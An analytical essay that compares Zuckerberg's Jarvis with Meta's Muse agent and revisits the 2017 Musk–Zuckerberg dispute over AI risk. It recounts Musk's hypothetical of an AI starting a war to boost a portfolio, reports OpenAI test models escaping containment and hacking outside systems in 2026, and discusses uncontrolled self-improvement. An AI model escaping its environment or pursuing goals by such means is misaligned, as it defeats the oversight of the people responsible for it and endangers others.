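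Muse is a fair sample of what agents could do in 2026 because little in it was new. Polat (2026), a product designer, argues in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* that its main abilities had existed for over a year in tools for more technical users, and that Meta's achievement was to package them well. Together, the reviews suggest that Muse is already useful for finding and sorting things, where its user can correct a mistake, but unreliable at finishing a transaction. Meta acknowledged at the launch that "Muse can and will still make mistakes", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

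### Zuckerberg's own assistant, ten years later

The closest comparison with Jarvis is the agent Zuckerberg says he uses. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that it brings him interesting information and helps him prototype ideas. It also monitors his sleep and watches him train, then gives feedback. It plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake together at weekends, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. PYMNTS cites a report that he had used Muse for baking and for criticism of his martial arts training, so the agent in the essay was probably an early version of Muse.

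Zuckerberg already wanted help with cooking in 2016, when he hoped to have Jarvis control his Big Green Egg, a ceramic barbecue. His 2016 cameras could tell him who was at the door, but commenting usefully on how someone trains is much harder, because the system has to follow what the body is doing. The only evidence for either assistant is his own account, and he is less neutral in 2026. The Jarvis note describes many things that went wrong, while the essay mentions no failures of his agent and came out four weeks before Meta launched Muse.

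Jarvis operated a house, whereas in the examples from 2026 the new agent gives advice and buys things. Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention lights, thermostats or door locks. Some of the old compatibility problem is gone, though. Muse can use a website with a cursor, as a person would, so the site's owner doesn't have to provide a special interface. According to The Rundown's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*, Meta says Muse can also write its own connections to services that accept commands from other programs, which Zuckerberg did by hand for his lights. The lever is still the obstacle to automating a toaster, and permission is the remaining obstacle for shops and email, as the PYMNTS reviewers found.

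Trust mattered little in 2016 because Zuckerberg was relying on his own code and company, but Muse's users have to rely on Meta. Tan gave the agent access to his bank accounts. Reece Rogers of Wired, whom The Week also quotes, found its browsing "genuinely impressive" but wondered whether it was more for collecting data about him than for helping him. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, recalled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. She also interviewed Sherry Turkle, who studies technology and the self at MIT. Turkle objected more to the baking than to the data, and asked what the AI was doing that "a loving father couldn't do". Her question could also apply to Jarvis, which played games with Max and could start her Mandarin lessons when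 she woke.

To address the worries about data, Meta requires a second program, the Sentinel, to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Meta also says it keeps conversations away from its advertising systems. It has promised that by the end of 2026 it will release a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". That wording implies that Meta can technically read what people give the current version.

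## The 2017 dispute with Elon Musk over AI "doomsday scenarios"

Seven months after publishing the Jarvis note, Zuckerberg argued publicly with Elon Musk over whether AI was dangerous. The dispute began on 15 July 2017, when Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that Musk called for regulation before anything went wrong, saying that afterwards would be too late. He contrasted AI with car accidents, plane crashes and bad drugs, which he said did not threaten civilization as a whole.

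Musk also said companies wouldn't slow down on their own because shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster, so regulators had to tell all the teams to "just pause and make sure this is safe". His example of the danger was an AI that starts a war through hacking and disinformation to raise the value of defense investments. In a version he told in a documentary, the AI's owner had only asked it to maximize the value of a portfolio. The AI in this story is misaligned, meaning its aims and behavior don't match what people intend, but it isn't malicious.

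On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered questions on Facebook Live while smoking meat in his backyard. A viewer had seen an interview in which Musk called AI his largest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) gives the fullest version of the answer. Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" and didn't understand "people who are naysayers and try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this "really negative" and added that "in some ways I actually think it's pretty irresponsible". He didn't name Musk in his answer, but the question had, and the press took the answer as an attack on Musk.

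Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July, without giving reasons: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post congratulating Facebook researchers on an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read the post as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough. An award for image recognition shows skill at building AI, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a much more capable system.

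### Zuckerberg's argument, step by step

It was an answer at a barbecue, so it would be unfair to expect much rigor. Still, it contains a recognizable argument:

1. People build things, and the world gets better.
2. AI will soon save lives, through safer cars and better diagnosis.
3. To argue against AI, or for slowing it down, is to argue against saving those lives.
4. It is therefore irresponsible to spread doomsday scenarios.

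Zuckerberg's optimism about building things fits the last two centuries reasonably well, but it relies on people being able to repair their mistakes. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. Musk claimed that AI might fail in a way that left nobody able to learn from it, and a long record of repairable failures is weak evidence about that. Zuckerberg did say in the same answer that people "need to be careful" about what they build and how, so he and Musk disagreed about how large the danger was and who should guard against it.

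The weakest step in Zuckerberg's argument is treating a warning as opposition. Musk ran a company that was developing self-driving cars, so he was an odd person to accuse of arguing against them. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes at length from an earnings call in early August, on which Musk said that he saw "great benefits" in AI and wasn't asking anyone to stop developing it. He wanted governments to understand the technology before deciding on rules. He called reports to the contrary a "straw man".

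That was not quite fair either, because three weeks earlier Musk had asked for regulators who could make every team pause, and Zuckerberg had objected to people "arguing for slowing down". If driverless cars save lives, a rule that postpones them by a year means that some people die whom the cars would have saved, and an honest argument for a pause has to include those deaths.

Zuckerberg defended this step better in his post of 25 July than in his answer on Sunday. "Improvements in basic research improve systems across so many different fields", he wrote, according to Teslarati's *Zuckerberg weighs in on AI after Musk's criticism of "limited" understanding*, naming medicine and self-driving cars among them. If the same research leads to both the car and the dangerous system, nobody can slow one without slowing the other. This argument was more convincing in 2017 than it is now. *Mark Zuckerberg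 says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If he is roughly right, slowing the most advanced AI would leave most of the benefits available.

The charge of irresponsibility doesn't follow even if the other steps in the argument are correct. A warning is irresponsible if the speaker has no good grounds for it, or if it does more harm than the danger justifies. Both conditions depend on how likely the danger is, and neither man gave an estimate in this exchange.

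### The benefits he promised within ten years

In his answer, Zuckerberg forecast that within five to ten years AI was "going to deliver so many improvements in the quality of our lives", as Axios quoted him. That window runs from July 2022 to July 2027, so it is still open. "So many improvements" is too vague to be proved wrong, but his two examples are easier to check.

Zuckerberg expected self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. The most careful comparison comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's record up to January 2025 with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused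 a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator.

The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over that distance. Zuckerberg was right that driverless cars could be safer, at least where Waymo operates, but wrong to describe them as "safer cars that aren't going to have accidents". He also spoke of what it would mean to "eliminate" car accidents as a cause of death, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk calls Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of Artificial Intelligence 'limited'*, and as of July 2027 that is not close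 to happening.

The best recent evidence on diagnosis is a study that Microsoft published in Science on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes how the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

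The emergency cases are more relevant to most patients, because the journal's cases are unusually difficult. The AI has a large lead on both sets of cases. But a simulated patient always has a known diagnosis, and the AI's answer doesn't affect anyone's health. Zuckerberg said AI would make us "able to better diagnose people when they're sick". That ability seems to exist well before his deadline, but it is less clear how many sick people have benefited from it.

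### Why the dismissal has no score

Zuckerberg's dismissal of doomsday can't be marked correct in the same way just because AI has caused no catastrophe on anything like the scale Musk described. If the risk was always tiny, the chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe was close to 100%. The chance was also close to 100% if the risk is grave but begins only when AI can outmaneuver people in most fields, because AI wasn't capable enough for most of that time. The lack of a catastrophe so far was equally likely under both theories, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

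The years without an AI disaster count against people who expected one by now, but Musk was not among them. In June 2017 he guessed that AI would surpass people at all tasks around 2030 to 2040, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk's Views on Artificial Intelligence Are 'Pretty Irresponsible'*. He added "I hope I'm wrong" and was responding to a survey in which experts had said 2060.

We can assess whether Musk's warnings look more or less reasonable now than they did in 2017. Many experts sided with Zuckerberg then. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had tried without success to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers," and most leaders in the field thought human-level AI was decades away.

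By late 2026 some of the most respected researchers sounded more like Musk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind deep learning, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all fields. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing the technology down. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*.

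Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, still says that companies should "run as fast as they can" unless they find a product unsafe. The security incidents of 2026 are harder evidence than expert opinion. That summer, OpenAI models got out of the environments that were supposed to contain them and hacked outside systems. Musk's story about the portfolio was meant to illustrate this kind of unintended failure of control. The failures were limited and repairable, so they don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but they make it much harder to call the worry imaginary.

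### What Zuckerberg says about the risks now

Zuckerberg's position has changed considerably since 2017. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release models for anyone to download and modify, as Fortune (2025) noted. In his July 2025 memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released in this way. The memo was mostly about benefits, but he no longer treated the danger as a concern only of naysayers.

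Zuckerberg went further in his August 2026 essay. In a section on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing control of our future, he writes that AI might "at worst" put humanity in peril. In 2017 he would presumably have called that a doomsday scenario. He still complains that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom", but now he says he can't understand why people who expect AI to take most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. This is a better objection than the old one because it is about whether the people giving the warnings believe them. The usual answer is that each developer expects the others to go ahead anyway.

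His remedy is to give everyone superintelligence, so that people and their agents check each other. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

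The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides before anything happens, but a virus can spread before anyone has a defense. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures, and says that society should adjust if harmful examples emerge. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that this offers no way to handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of". Musk made essentially the same point to the governors about regulating too late.

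Zuckerberg's remedy has another problem, based on his own numbers. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction, and suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. With that gain, a system using 1% of the world's computing power would have more intelligence than the systems using the other 99%. He wants labs to commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to serving people. But if they used 80% for that and 20% for self-improvement, a hundredfold gain would give the self-improving systems 25 times as much intelligence as the rest. The plan works only if everyone else gets the improvements almost immediately. Zuckerberg does say that rivals copy innovations within months, but that may be too slow if the system keeps improving.

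Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg answered on 15 September, without naming him, that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay Muse for several months to work on safety. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he wrote. He argued that the incentives would be enough because customers won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

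Both incentives are real, but they leave gaps. Customers punish an agent that fails them, and have less reason to punish one that harms someone else on their instructions. They also can't stop using a model that hasn't been released, and the OpenAI models that escaped in the summer were still in testing. Liability applies in such cases, but no company can pay for harm that costs more than everything it owns. Barmann (2026) is hostile to Zuckerberg throughout *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, but fairly asks where Meta fits into the "balance of power" that Zuckerberg appeals to in closing.

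The example of Muse is also weaker than it looks. Delaying a shopping assistant costs a company some sales, but delaying its next, more powerful model could leave it behind its competitors. Zuckerberg had made this point himself in the essay five weeks earlier, where he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and wrote that any lab that held back from self-improvement would "inherently fall behind". Musk described this competitive pressure in 2017, and it is the main reason for wanting a slowdown to be coordinated.

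Some of the unease comes from inside Meta. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic employee published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement. He also criticized the "lazy thinking" in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable, Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. In July, Zuckerberg had written that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). But Wang also said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and praised Zuckerberg's call to limit the computing power that labs spend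 on self-improvement.

Meta has accepted some outside checks. In the essay, Zuckerberg promised that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release against them, though he acknowledged that Meta remains a "founder-controlled company". He was at the White House on 29 September, when AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Meta is one of six companies that have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor can find problems that a lab has missed or played down. That agreement doesn't require Meta to slow down, so it fits fairly well with what Zuckerberg wrote in September.

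### Musk's record

Musk's largest claim, that AI is civilization's greatest risk, can't be judged right or wrong in 2026, and neither can Zuckerberg's dismissal. Musk guessed that AI would beat people at everything by 2030 to 2040. Those dates haven't arrived, but his guess looks better than the 2060 estimate from the experts he disagreed with. He was also early in saying that competition would stop companies from slowing down on their own, which many people who run AI companies now say.

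Musk's conduct is harder to defend. *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that by the time of the dispute he had helped create OpenAI, a nonprofit that would develop AI to help people and not hurt them. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and that same year he founded a competing lab, xAI, now part of SpaceX. He backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but on the day of Wang's warning in November he wrote that SpaceX would use "a lot" of superintelligence in the future.

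Zuckerberg's question about people who fear AI and rush to build it therefore applies to Musk about as well as to anyone. Musk could answer that he said in 2017 that all the teams would have to pause together, and that stopping alone would only leave AI development to others. That position is consistent, but it also lets him support a pause without giving anything up for as long as nobody agrees to one.
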